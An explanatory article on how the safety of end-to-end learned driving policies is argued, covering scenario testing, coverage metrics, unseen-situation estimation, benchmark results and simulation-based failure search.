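# How the safety of end-to-end learned driving systems is argued when test coverage cannot be proven

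## Why a learned driving policy cannot be verified part by part

An automated vehicle runs software that turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. For most of the field's history, engineers built this software as a chain of separate programs, each with its own job. Several companies have now replaced much or all of that chain with an end-to-end policy, which engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control command. Anyone who wants to put such a vehicle on the road has to give some reason to believe it is safe enough. With the older design, engineers could check each program and then check how the programs worked together. An end-to-end policy has few parts to check, and nobody can show that a list of test situations contains everything the vehicle will meet.

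How much a developer must prove about a driving system's safety depends on whether a human supervises it. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, called driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises and remains responsible. From Level 3 upward, the system is called an automated driving system (ADS) and does the whole driving task within stated conditions, without human supervision. A person must still take over when a Level 3 system requests it, but Level 4 removes that requirement. The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work are called its operational design domain (ODD).

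The level indicates who is responsible, not how the software works. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described both driverless robotaxis in three Texas cities and self-driving software in 1.3 million vehicles. The safety argument for a Tesla supervised by its owner relies partly on the owner's attention, while the argument for a driverless robotaxi has to rely on the software alone.

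### One pedestrian, two designs

Suppose a car is doing 40 km/h along a street of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead.

In a modular system, four programs deal with this in turn. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects. One entry might be a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, two metres to the right of the car's path, walking left at 1.4 metres per second. Prediction works out where each object will probably be over the next few seconds, which for the pedestrian is in front of the car in about a second and a half. Planning chooses a path and a speed, in this case braking hard and staying in the lane, and control converts the plan into brake pressure and a steering angle.

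Engineers can verify a modular driving system part by part because they can read what each program passes to the next. Each program has a written requirement. Perception, for example, might have to report any pedestrian who is at least half visible within 50 metres, and do so within a fifth of a second. A test team can run that program alone on thousands of labelled images and count the misses. If the car brakes late on the road, engineers check each program's output in the log. If the pedestrian is missing from the object list, they look at perception; if the pedestrian is listed but was forecast to stand still, they look at prediction. They repair that program, repeat its tests and check its connections to the others. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), credits the modular design with similar advantages, namely a clear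 technical objective for each module and failures that people can interpret fairly easily.

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a dead sensor or a software error. The manufacturer works out what could happen if a component malfunctions, rates the hazard, and assigns safety requirements to the components involved. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, a field the industry calls safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. For example, a camera may be working perfectly but produce images that do not separate a dark coat from a dark van. The developer must look for such conditions and reduce the risk from them.

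Checking a modular system part by part never proved that it was safe. Its perception program is usually a neural network itself, and no one has fully specified what a pedestrian looks like. The car can also drive badly even when every part passes its tests. Guan and colleagues point out that engineers may tune a detector to a score only weakly related to good planning, and that planners may work from delayed or simplified summaries that omit information the sensors captured. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the work of building and maintaining the connections between modules among the design's main drawbacks. Still, with the modular method, engineers had a place to look when something went wrong and could test a repair without starting again.

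In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy said that Tesla's end-to-end network no longer performs explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries before producing an action. Its input comes from seven or eight five-megapixel cameras, with about 30 seconds of history, and amounts to roughly two billion tokens, the small units into which a network's input is divided. Its output is about two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. When the same pedestrian's shoulder appears beyond the edge of the van, some pixel values change, the change passes through the network's layers, and a braking command results if training has produced that response.

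Developers train the network by showing it a lot of driving and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until that output is close to what a good driver did. They may add trial and error in simulation. Training adjusts every layer using gradients, which are calculations of how each weight should change to reduce the error. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as writing that gradients "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs".

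Elluswamy's favourite example in support of the design is a puddle on a two-way road. A car can drive through the water or swing into the oncoming lane, and the right choice depends on how far ahead the road is visible, whether anything is coming and how deep the puddle looks. Programmers can write a rule against oncoming lanes and another against puddles, but they then need a rule for weighing the two, and the same problem recurs in thousands of other small dilemmas. He concedes that a modular system is easier to debug, but says its ceiling is "quite low". Tesla chose the example clips and sells the product, so the clips are weak evidence of how often the network chooses well. The complaint about interfaces is better supported, since Guan and colleagues make it independently.

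### What training takes away

Verifying a system part by part starts with a written requirement for each part, and a learned driving policy has none. The developer instead has a collection of recordings and a training objective, which scores how closely the output matches good driving. Neither includes a rule for pedestrians who step out from behind vans. Engineers can still write a requirement for the whole vehicle, such as that it shall stop for a pedestrian who emerges at a given distance, but they can check it only by testing the whole vehicle.

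Engineers can neither set a requirement for object detection nor test it on its own, because an end-to-end policy has no separate detector to run on labelled images. They also cannot trace a failure to its cause. If the car brakes late for the pedestrian, the log contains video, two output numbers and a very large quantity of arithmetic between them. The training data may have had too few people emerging from behind vans, or the network may have learned a spurious correlation, a feature that happened to accompany braking in the recordings without being a reason to brake. Elluswamy gives shaking tree branches as an example. A policy that relies on such a correlation passes every test in which the correlation holds.

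The developers of a modular system fix a fault by replacing one program, while an end-to-end team normally adds data and retrains the network. Retraining can alter behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault, and strictly speaking, earlier test results apply only to the old network. Elluswamy argues that a large enough network, trained on all the hard cases at once, avoids the "whack-a-mole" in which one fix breaks something else. He adds that developers still need good evaluation to catch such breakage before release.

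In practice, Tesla addresses this problem by replaying old failures. After its software once passed too close to a pedestrian, the company tested a newer network on a simulated version of the scene. The newer network began moving aside earlier, as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. This is good evidence that it handles that scene better, but the test does not show why, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to other scenes.

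According to *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026), the ISO 26262 standard allocates requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list, but these are hardest to list for the end-to-end policies that perform best.

### From one network to two systems side by side

Guan and colleagues call a driving system "end-to-end" if its developers optimise it as a whole, from input to driving output, with a driving action or plan as the final objective. Such a system can still have plenty of internal structure. For example, the influential research system UniAD has recognisable stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its developers trained them to improve the final plan.

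As Tesla describes it, its system is closest to the single-network design. The network can also output objects, traffic lights, a 3D reconstruction or an explanation in words, which engineers use for debugging. But in an earlier talk under the same title (February 2026), Elluswamy said that such outputs can be attached during training and detached when the car drives, so the steering command need not pass through them. Each car also has two computers that cross-check each other, which protects against a failed chip but much less against a mistake that the networks on both computers have learned from the same data.

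Wayve, a British company, takes a similar approach. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, chief executive Alex Kendall agreed when an interviewer summed up its system as sensor inputs, motion output and a gigantic neural net between them. He added that Wayve can't just add data and hope that hallucinations (confident errors) disappear, and that the architecture has to be functionally safe and support a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This is pressing because Wayve plans to use one platform for everything from "hands off" driver assistance to "eyes off" driving at Levels 3 and 4, according to its February 2026 funding announcement, published by its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

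Waymo runs the longest-established robotaxi service. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with distinct components that engineers train end to end. The components exchange embeddings, which are strings of numbers without a fixed human meaning, and readable items such as objects and elements of the road layout. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. In the case of the pedestrian behind the van, engineers could look up an object entry, and the check could reject a path through that spot. The engineers still could not fully explain the path, because the embeddings influence it too.

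Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses the old approach as "modular spaghetti" but also warns that pure end-to-end networks risk "black box failures". Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo competes with the companies it is criticising, and its system differs from theirs less than its criticism suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo's commercial cars also run on a model trained end to end. Waymo also describes its checking layer as "AI-based", so part of the verification problem moves into the checker.

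NVIDIA's announcement of the DRIVE AV software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA describes an end-to-end stack for the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. In January 2026 NVIDIA described the same pairing for the new S-Class, whose architecture it calls "L4-ready". Engineers can verify a classical stack part by part, but they also have to show that it intervenes when the learned policy errs and only then, which depends on what the learned policy does.

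### The coverage problem

For all these designs, much of the safety argument therefore depends on testing the vehicle as a whole. Let X be the set of all situations the vehicle can meet inside its ODD, where a situation includes the road, the behaviour of everyone on it, the light, the weather and the state of the sensors. A test programme runs a finite number of these situations, x₁ to xₙ, each a concrete scenario with a value for every parameter. Passing x₁ shows that the vehicle behaves acceptably in x₁, but the safety claim covers all of X.

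X is open because the ODD sets its limits without listing its contents. For example, "dry city streets by day" includes cyclists who fall into the car's path and the flock of chickens that Elluswamy often shows in talks. Testers can measure scenario coverage, the share of situations they have tested, only for a set that someone has defined.

A learned driving policy takes raw sensor data as input, so one situation described in ordinary words corresponds to an enormous number of possible inputs. A pedestrian may wear any coat, the light may vary, and the camera lens may be clean or dirty. A test result for one input may not hold for similar inputs. Engineers who test a braking formula at 30 and 50 km/h can trust it at 40 because they know that stopping distance rises steadily with speed. They can't assume that a neural network will behave as predictably between tested inputs unless someone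 proves that it does.

Ghalan and colleagues give a worked example. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car at a constant 20 miles per hour, then took pairs of images from the same camera positions, one in clear weather and one in fog, and blended them so that a single number from 0 to 1 set the strength of the fog. From the trained weights they calculated how far the steering would drift, averaged along the route. On their scale 1.0 is the tolerance: a steady error of that size, held for 1.85 seconds, uses up the 0.67 metres the car has to spare on either side in its lane. These are the results on an urban road for a network that had trained only on clear weather:

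| Condition | Drift at full strength | Worst drift at any single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at strength 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at strength 0.60 |

Anyone who checked only the clear images and the full-strength ones would have passed the network on both.

The fog result only slightly exceeds the limit, so low sun is the stronger case. Blending two images is also not quite equivalent to thinning the fog, and the team has not yet run driving tests at the intermediate strengths. In simulation, this network left its lane on every lap in full fog and in full low sun, even though the calculated drift was within tolerance in both conditions, so the drift figure must omit something that matters in actual driving. Even so, the calculation shows that the worst point can lie between two acceptable ones. It shows this in networks that are tiny by commercial standards, with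 a single disturbance and only steering to control.

More tests would not give full coverage, because the urban route had 133 camera positions, and trying ten strengths at each, in every combination, would take 10¹³³ runs. Results also did not carry over from one operational design domain (ODD) to another. The network that Ghalan and colleagues trained on clear weather for a highway held its lane in fog, but its counterpart for the urban road, which had tighter bends, did not.

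A driving policy's actions also determine its later inputs. Guan and colleagues describe how a learned policy that strays slightly from its teacher's behaviour reaches positions that are rare in the training data, where it makes more errors, until the car leaves its route or collides with something. An open-loop test cannot reveal this because it only compares the policy's output with a recording. A closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change what the sensors pick up next, can reveal it, at least in the situations tested.

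Testers can make a weaker claim with more confidence by sampling situations at random from real traffic. This lets them estimate an upper limit on how often the policy fails without knowing where it fails, but the number of miles required is a serious obstacle.

What is left over has a name. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has dealt with all known hazards, and it includes hazards that nobody has identified. ISO 21448 asks developers to reduce it to an acceptable level, and they can't simply add it up, since part of it comes from situations missing from every list. They argue instead from several kinds of evidence:

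- tests on selected scenarios
- falsification, a deliberate search for situations in which the system fails, mostly in simulation
- simulator credibility, meaning documented evidence that simulated results predict results on the road
- miles driven, and the failure rate those miles can rule out
- crash rates set against a human benchmark
- inspection of the network, and runtime guards that check or override its output
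- a safety case that ties the rest together, with in-service monitoring once the system is on the road

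## What scenario tests cover and what they miss

In a scenario test, engineers put the vehicle, or a simulated copy of it, into a chosen traffic situation and check what it does. They do not need access to the software's internals, so the method suits an end-to-end policy as well as a modular one. A failed test is strong evidence of a fault because others can rerun the test and see the same failure. Most of the argument over scenario testing is about how far a pass generalizes beyond the situation tested.

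### From a sentence to a verdict

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario turns the sentence into parameters with ranges: the car travels at 20 to 50 km/h, and the pedestrian walks at 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second and appears 10 to 50 metres ahead. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, say 40 km/h, 1.4 metres per second and 20 metres. Engineers can run only concrete scenarios, and one logical scenario contains infinitely many of them, so someone has to choose which ones to run.

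Test scenarios come from several sources. Crash records are one, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has published a list of typical pre-crash situations that benchmark designers still use. But crash records reflect the mistakes of human drivers, and a neural network makes different ones. Driving logs are another source, and they show traffic when nothing goes badly wrong. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) checks such logs for 95 types of conflict that an earlier study recorded among human drivers, such as a turn across another car's path. People label some ten-second clips, a large vision-language model learns from them and labels many more, and a small network that needs less computation then learns to imitate the large model. Developers can use the results to see which conflicts are rare in their data, although errors in the early labels carry through to the small network's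 labels.

Experts also write lists of scenarios, usually from a hazard analysis. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a language model to turn hazard descriptions into code for CARLA, an open driving simulator. The model produced 1,000 scenarios in 2.3 hours, compared with 45 hours by hand. Of the 200 scenarios checked, 91.5% matched the description, so about one in twelve tested something else. Search algorithms can also look for situations in which a system fails.

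Test teams run scenarios in a simulator, on a closed track or on public roads. A simulator is cheap and lets them set every parameter, but its results are useful only if they hold on the road. On a track they have a real car and real sensors but can do far fewer runs, and on public roads they control almost nothing. Choosing simulated routes at random doesn't guarantee variety. CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts in total, so a random route will rarely include one.

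Testers must then decide what counts as a pass. The simplest rule is that the car must not hit anything. Many teams add a margin such as time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. For the pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h, that is 1.8 seconds. Chandra Shekar and Arab treated anything below 1.2 seconds as a violation. Their summary also shows how much a verdict depends on judgement. They rated one pedestrian scenario "low" risk despite a collision, because the car had braked early. They also gave the minimum distance for that scenario as 30 metres, which is impossible if the car hit somebody.

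A rule can also be too easy to satisfy. A car that refuses to move will pass most safety tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a less obvious example. A car has to merge onto a main road while another vehicle approaches along that road at the same speed. The two collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time, so if their starting distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, the car can ignore the other vehicle and still pass. Li and colleagues call this false acceptance, and they argue that a test should count only if the car would have failed it by carrying on at the same speed.

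ISO 34505, an international standard for testing automated driving systems, sets out how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. A test case adds the details needed to run the scenario and judge the outcome, including an objective, the steps, the test platform and the expected result. SUNRISE, a European research project, has a framework for the whole process that builds on a United Nations test method. Under this framework, engineers create scenarios, assign each one to a simulator, track or road, run it, evaluate the result, decide whether the evidence is good enough, and keep monitoring the vehicles in service.

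*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews six scenario properties that SUNRISE users can measure: completeness, coverage, criticality (how dangerous a scenario is), diversity, exposure (how often it occurs in traffic) and complexity. Coverage is how well a set of scenarios spans the ODD. Completeness is whether the description of a single scenario contains everything relevant. De Gelder and colleagues point out that if a system's response depends on the colour of the car in front, the description must include the colour. The engineers of an end-to-end policy have no object list to consult and don't know whether colour matters, so they can't tell when a description is complete.

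### Two ways to count coverage

To put a number on coverage, engineers divide each parameter's range into bins and count the bins they have tested. Suppose parameter j has Nⱼ bins and the tests have reached Tⱼ of them. Its coverage is

Cⱼ = Tⱼ / Nⱼ

and an overall score is the weighted average of these figures, with weights that add up to one:

Index = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₖCₖ

Joint coverage is stricter. If D is the number of distinct combinations the team has run, then

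Joint coverage = D / (N₁ × N₂ × … × Nₖ)

The two can differ enormously. Chandra Shekar and Arab used the weighted average, under the name Scenario Coverage Index, with these parameters:

| Parameter | Range | Bins tested |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20 to 50 km/h | 7 of 7 |
| Speed of the pedestrian or cyclist | 0.5 to 2.5 m/s | 5 of 5 |
| Angle of approach | 30 to 100 degrees | 8 of 8 |
| Initial distance | 10 to 50 m | 9 of 9 |
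| Time of appearance | 0 to 5 s | 6 of 6 |

Every parameter scores 100%, so the index is 1.0, which they describe as "comprehensive exploration" of the parameter space. But the grid has 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 cells, and they ran 1,024 scenarios, which cover at most 6.8% of it. Even that figure is too high, because half of the runs were encounters between vehicles, with no pedestrian or cyclist whose speed could vary. The other 512 runs can have reached at most 3.4% of the cells, and they were spread over three types of scenario (an adult crossing, a child running out and a cyclist), each of which needs its own grid.

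A team could score 1.0 on this index with nine runs. No parameter has more than nine values, so nine runs are enough to use every value at least once, and they would cover 0.06% of the grid. Chandra Shekar and Arab also state that they tested 87% of the "critical" combinations, but the figure is less useful because they don't say how many such combinations there were. They tested CARLA's own rule-based autopilot, which collided in 127 of the 1,024 runs.

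A run took 20 to 25 seconds, so one computer could run the full grid of 15,120 cells in about four days. But adding ten levels each of rain, brightness and clothing colour would multiply the grid by a thousand, and the same computer would need about eleven years. Engineers would want to include these parameters when testing an end-to-end policy, because the policy takes in raw images.

Leaving parameters out of the grid raises the coverage figure, so the figure means little unless the grid is reported with it. Pairwise coverage is a compromise that counts the pairs of parameter values that have occurred together in a run. This grid has 485 such pairs, and a team needs at least 72 runs to include them all. Those runs catch failures that depend on two parameters, but can miss one that occurs only when the car is fast, the pedestrian is slow and the angle is shallow.

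Full joint coverage isn't quite the right target either. In one corner of the grid, a pedestrian is 10 metres from a car travelling at 50 km/h. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 12 metres to stop, so no driver could pass that test by braking. Even a full grid can also miss the worst case, which may lie between the tested values, as it did in the fog calculation by Ghalan and colleagues.

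Two of the index's creators later checked it against a case in which they knew the full answer. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and carries on forwards. The controller has no perception and produces a fixed schedule of steering, throttle, brake and gear commands for each manoeuvre, with conditions for switching from one phase to the next, so it isn't an end-to-end policy. Its developers had tuned it on dry asphalt from a single starting state, where it succeeded 90.11% of the time.

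The team ran 1,152 trials in CARLA, covering every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four speed thresholds, three heading thresholds, day and night, and three lengths of run after the manoeuvre. The car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active, and to have stopped spinning and sliding by the time the controller handed back control. It completed the turn in 18.7% of trials and met both conditions in 16.9%.

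Because the team had results for the full grid, it could replay a search that runs fewer trials, picking its test points step by step, and see what that search missed. After 631 trials the search had tried every value of every parameter, so the coverage index was 1.0. It had still missed 14 of the 195 successful trials, including two small regions where the manoeuvre sometimes works, and had left one of the twelve combinations of thresholds untried. As a better measure, the team proposes the share of the boundary between success and failure that the search has found. That share was 93%, but the team could calculate it only because it had already run the full grid.

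The fall from 90.11% to 16.9% is less dramatic than it looks, because 16.9% is an average over a grid of settings that the testers chose. It does not estimate how often the controller would fail on a road. The grid included the controller's own speed and heading thresholds, and nobody would deploy it with the bad settings. Six of the twelve threshold combinations had no successes, while about a third of the trials with the other six succeeded. Every trial that began half a second after the simulator placed the car also failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension, which is a peculiarity of the simulator.

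The finding about pass criteria is more troubling, because a team that relied on the looser score supplied with the test software would have picked one of the worst settings. That score also counted turning after the controller had handed back control. The best of the twelve threshold combinations succeeded 54.2% of the time on that score but never under the stricter test, since the car typically stopped turning at about 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way.

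### Estimating what nobody has seen

Coverage compares tests with a list, so a situation missing from the list has no effect on it. There is, however, a way to estimate how much is missing. It comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Record N encounters in ordinary traffic, sort them into types, and let n₁ be the number of types that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next encounter belongs to a type not yet seen is then roughly

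U ≈ n₁ / N

If a developer logs 1,000 encounters and finds 12 types that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 12 / 1,000, or 1.2% (about one in 83). The estimate comes from comparing each logged encounter with the other 999. An encounter would have been new if its type appears only once in the log, which is true of 12 encounters.

The estimate is rough because there are so few rare types. If another 8 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.2% to 2.2%.

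The formula depends on strong assumptions. The encounters must be independent draws from the traffic the car will meet in service, so the formula works for driving logs but not for scenarios that engineers picked because they looked difficult. Even driving logs may not meet this condition, since clips from the same traffic jam are not independent and a log from Phoenix is weak evidence about traffic in Oslo. The labelling system must also allow for new types. If it has to put each clip into one of 95 categories, a 96th can never appear, however strange the clip. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the encounters. If they treat "a child from behind a bus" and "an adult from behind a van" as one type, there will be fewer types seen once and the estimate will fall, although the road is just as varied.

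The estimate gives the share of encounters that are new, and says nothing about how dangerous they are. A developer who wants to be cautious can assume that the car fails in all of them. If type k makes up a share pₖ of encounters and the car fails in a fraction fₖ of those, its overall failure rate is then at most

p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + U

With U at 1.2%, even a car that handles every known type perfectly could fail in one encounter in 83, which is too often to support a safety claim. If even one type has been seen only once, the developer needs a million encounters to bring the estimate down to one in a million. Good-Turing estimation is therefore more useful for showing that a log is too small than for showing that it is large enough.

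### How end-to-end policies have done

Researchers usually test end-to-end policies on a standard set of simulated routes, such as Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test that runs in CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. By this measure, the best research policies appear to need little further improvement.

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, LEAD and SimLingo, on 100 new routes with common hazards: 75 through road works, 10 with jaywalking pedestrians, and 15 with a person or cyclist hidden behind a vehicle or building. LEAD drives with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. SimLingo uses only cameras and includes a small language model. The routes were in CARLA towns from the training set, and the scoring was the same as in Bench2Drive.

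| | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, Bench2Drive | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Driving score, Safe2Drive | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Success rate, Bench2Drive | 82.10% | 67.27% |
| Success rate, Safe2Drive | 37.00% | 48.00% |
| Safe2Drive routes with a collision | 43% | 45% |

The policy with the higher score on the old routes did slightly worse on the new ones. Both policies had difficulty where traffic cones marked out a different lane, and SimLingo hit fixed objects on 18% of routes on a clear day and 48% on a stormy night. LEAD ran a red light on three routes, all in clear daylight. SimLingo did so on six, four of them in clear daylight. There are too few cases to show that good weather makes red lights harder to handle, but they rule out poor visibility as the explanation.

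The new routes are different and deliberately difficult, so the drop doesn't measure how often either policy would crash in normal traffic. Some subsets are also tiny. LEAD collided on 70% of the jaywalking routes and SimLingo on 50%, but there were only ten such routes. Sahu and colleagues also propose a safety score, on which LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27, but most of that further drop comes from multiplying the result by a measure of ride smoothness.

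It is also unclear whether a good driver could have avoided every collision. In one run, a child dashes across the road on a stormy night. The child is visible to LEAD's camera for 1.2 seconds before impact. The policy brakes, then speeds up again and hits the child at 21 km/h, which is plainly bad driving. SimLingo has only 0.65 seconds and hits the child at 36 km/h. At that speed the car covers 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds, and it needs about 6 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once. SimLingo's mistake was to approach so fast in such weather. Still, road works and people stepping into the street are part of everyday driving, and LEAD's score of 94.70 did not indicate that it would handle them so badly.

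Critical configuration testing uses only scenarios in which the car can avoid a crash. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) apply it to four open research policies, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. In most of these tests, the car has to give way to a vehicle on another road or in another lane. They first measure how quickly the car can accelerate and brake, then calculate the smallest gap in which it could still go first. If the car needs two seconds to reach the point where the paths meet, and the other vehicle approaches at 50 km/h, that vehicle must be at least 28 metres away. They also calculate how much room the car needs to stop behind a stationary vehicle on the far side, and then vary both distances around these limits. The car always has a safe response, even if it is only to wait, so any crash is a failure of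 the tested policy.

All four policies crashed while merging, mostly near the point where waiting stops being the only safe choice. Results also varied between runs of the same test, partly because the simulator produces slightly different sensor data each time. In one setting, five InterFuser runs ended in two safe merges, one safe wait and two accidents.

The team then ran the same policies on four sets of routes for the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking based on longer drives through simulated traffic. The ranking missed most of what the earlier tests had found. Three of the four policies had no recorded merging accidents, because the traffic rarely produced a tight gap. Other vehicles were at fault in 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, but those accidents still lowered the tested policy's score. Transfuser came second overall, although it caused more accidents in ordinary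 traffic than any other policy.

Critical configuration testing also missed a failure. Its traffic-light tests concentrate on the moment when the light changes, and InterFuser and MILE did very well in them. But when the researchers simply showed them a red light, both policies drove through it. They had passed the difficult tests because they ignored the light, so a method designed to prevent false acceptance had produced it. The long drives did expose the red-light violations, and Li and colleagues conclude that testers need both ordinary drives and carefully constructed hard cases.

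### Whether a pass carries over

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, the same team asks why anybody should expect a pass to apply beyond the situation tested. Engineers in other fields can justify that expectation by testing the worst case, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Li and colleagues argue that most testing of automated driving relies on the same logic without checking that it applies.

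Li and colleagues call one merge harder than another if every manoeuvre that would be safe in the harder one would also be safe in the easier one. Moving the approaching vehicle further away therefore makes a merge easier, because whatever worked with the smaller gap still works. If a policy passes the harder merge, a safe manoeuvre must exist in the easier one, but the policy might not choose it. They call a policy rational if it passes every test that is easier than one it has passed, and they checked this property in eight open driving systems, four modular and four end-to-end.

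All four end-to-end policies failed some tests that were easier than ones they had passed. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the affected scenario types. Baidu's Apollo was the only modular system to do the same, in 3.9% of lane changes. In another test, LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres away, but it stopped and waited when the researchers added a second car ten metres behind the first. The second car should not have affected a driver merging ahead of the first.

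A further assumption is that if a car completes a manoeuvre, it would also have completed it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues call this determinacy, and found that it failed even more widely. CARLA's rule-based autopilot, starting at 5 metres per second, crossed safely ahead of an approaching vehicle. At one point on the way, it was doing 6.3 metres per second and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test in exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the two vehicles collided. None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. Without determinacy, they write, even checking that a system brakes for an obstacle "may require an infinite number of tests".

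If a policy had both properties, one pass at the smallest feasible gap would cover all larger gaps, and one long manoeuvre would cover every starting point along it. Li and colleagues show that testers could then calculate their coverage for this family of scenarios from a modest number of runs. But they find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end system. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) goes further, arguing that AI components alone can't currently provide the reliability that critical systems need, which he puts at around one failure in 100 million hours. He wants a modular architecture that combines neural networks with explicit reasoning, although much of the industry has been moving away from modular designs.

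The evidence for this critique has limits. The eight systems are open software, most of it several years old, and the end-to-end ones drove at little more than walking or jogging pace. The percentages come from tests concentrated around the most difficult gaps, so they don't show how often such failures occur in traffic. The four modular systems also failed often at intersections with yield signs, in 48% to 61% of cases near the limit, compared with 60% to 72% for three of the end-to-end policies. Still, a few counterexamples are enough to show that passing a hard test does not guarantee passing an easier one. A larger commercial policy may well be more consistent, but its developer would have to demonstrate that.

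Despite these limits, there is a good case for scenario tests, because they can be useful without proving that a system is safe in general. A car that can't stop for a child in clear weather shouldn't be on the road, and a test will reveal that failure even if the list of scenarios is incomplete. De Gelder and colleagues say their criticality measures help testers find and prioritise the scenarios that matter but "do not establish the overall safety" of a system by themselves. In the SUNRISE framework, test results form part of a wider safety argument, and monitoring continues after approval.

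Perhaps the best use of scenario tests for an end-to-end policy is to repeat them after each retraining. A fixed set can show that the new network has lost an ability the old one had, and the set doesn't have to be complete, because the comparison is between two versions on the same tests.

Scenario testing works only if the developer takes two precautions. One is to run each scenario many times, because results vary a lot between identical runs. A policy that crashes one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run, and a 33% chance of passing five in a row. The other is to keep some scenarios away from the people who train the network. Developers add failed scenarios to the training data, and after that a pass may show only that the network has learned those particular scenes.

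## Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can use an algorithm to search for the situations that a policy handles worst, instead of writing test scenarios by hand. The algorithm runs the policy in a simulator, measures how close the car came to an accident, and uses the result to choose a more dangerous situation for the next run. Like an ordinary scenario test, this method can work without access to the policy's internals. It can also find failures that the people who write scenario lists would never have thought of.

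*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for such a search. Below, x stands for everything the tester controls in a run, such as a pedestrian's walking speed or the movements of other cars, and p(x) is the probability of x in real traffic.

| Task | What the tester looks for | What a result establishes |
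|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x in which the policy breaks a safety rule | The policy can fail, at least in this simulator |
| Most likely failure analysis | The failing x with the highest p(x) | A failure at least this likely exists |
| Failure probability estimation | The total probability of all failing x | How often the policy fails, if p is right and the search missed no important failures |

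These searches do not verify the policy, which would require proving that no x makes it break the rule. However many simulated runs succeed, they cannot prove that a car always stops for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, though one failure would disprove it. Verification tools analyse a system's equations or weights instead of sampling its behaviour. Corso and colleagues note that this works for small neural networks, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it. For an end-to-end policy, the proof would also need a mathematical definition of every camera image that contains a pedestrian.

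### The search loop

Take the pedestrian behind the van again. The tester fixes the street and the parked vehicles and leaves the pedestrian's speed and distance open. The search then runs as follows:

1. The optimiser, a program that picks the next test, proposes a value of x, say 1.4 metres per second and 20 metres.
2. The simulator sets up the scene, and the policy drives through it in closed loop.
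3. A scoring program calculates the robustness, which is the distance from a violation. If the rule is to stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian, the robustness is the smallest gap during the run minus 1 metre.
4. If the robustness is below zero, the tester saves x as a failure.
5. The optimiser adds the new score to its records and proposes the next x.
6. The loop ends when the computing budget runs out, or at the first failure if the tester needs only one.

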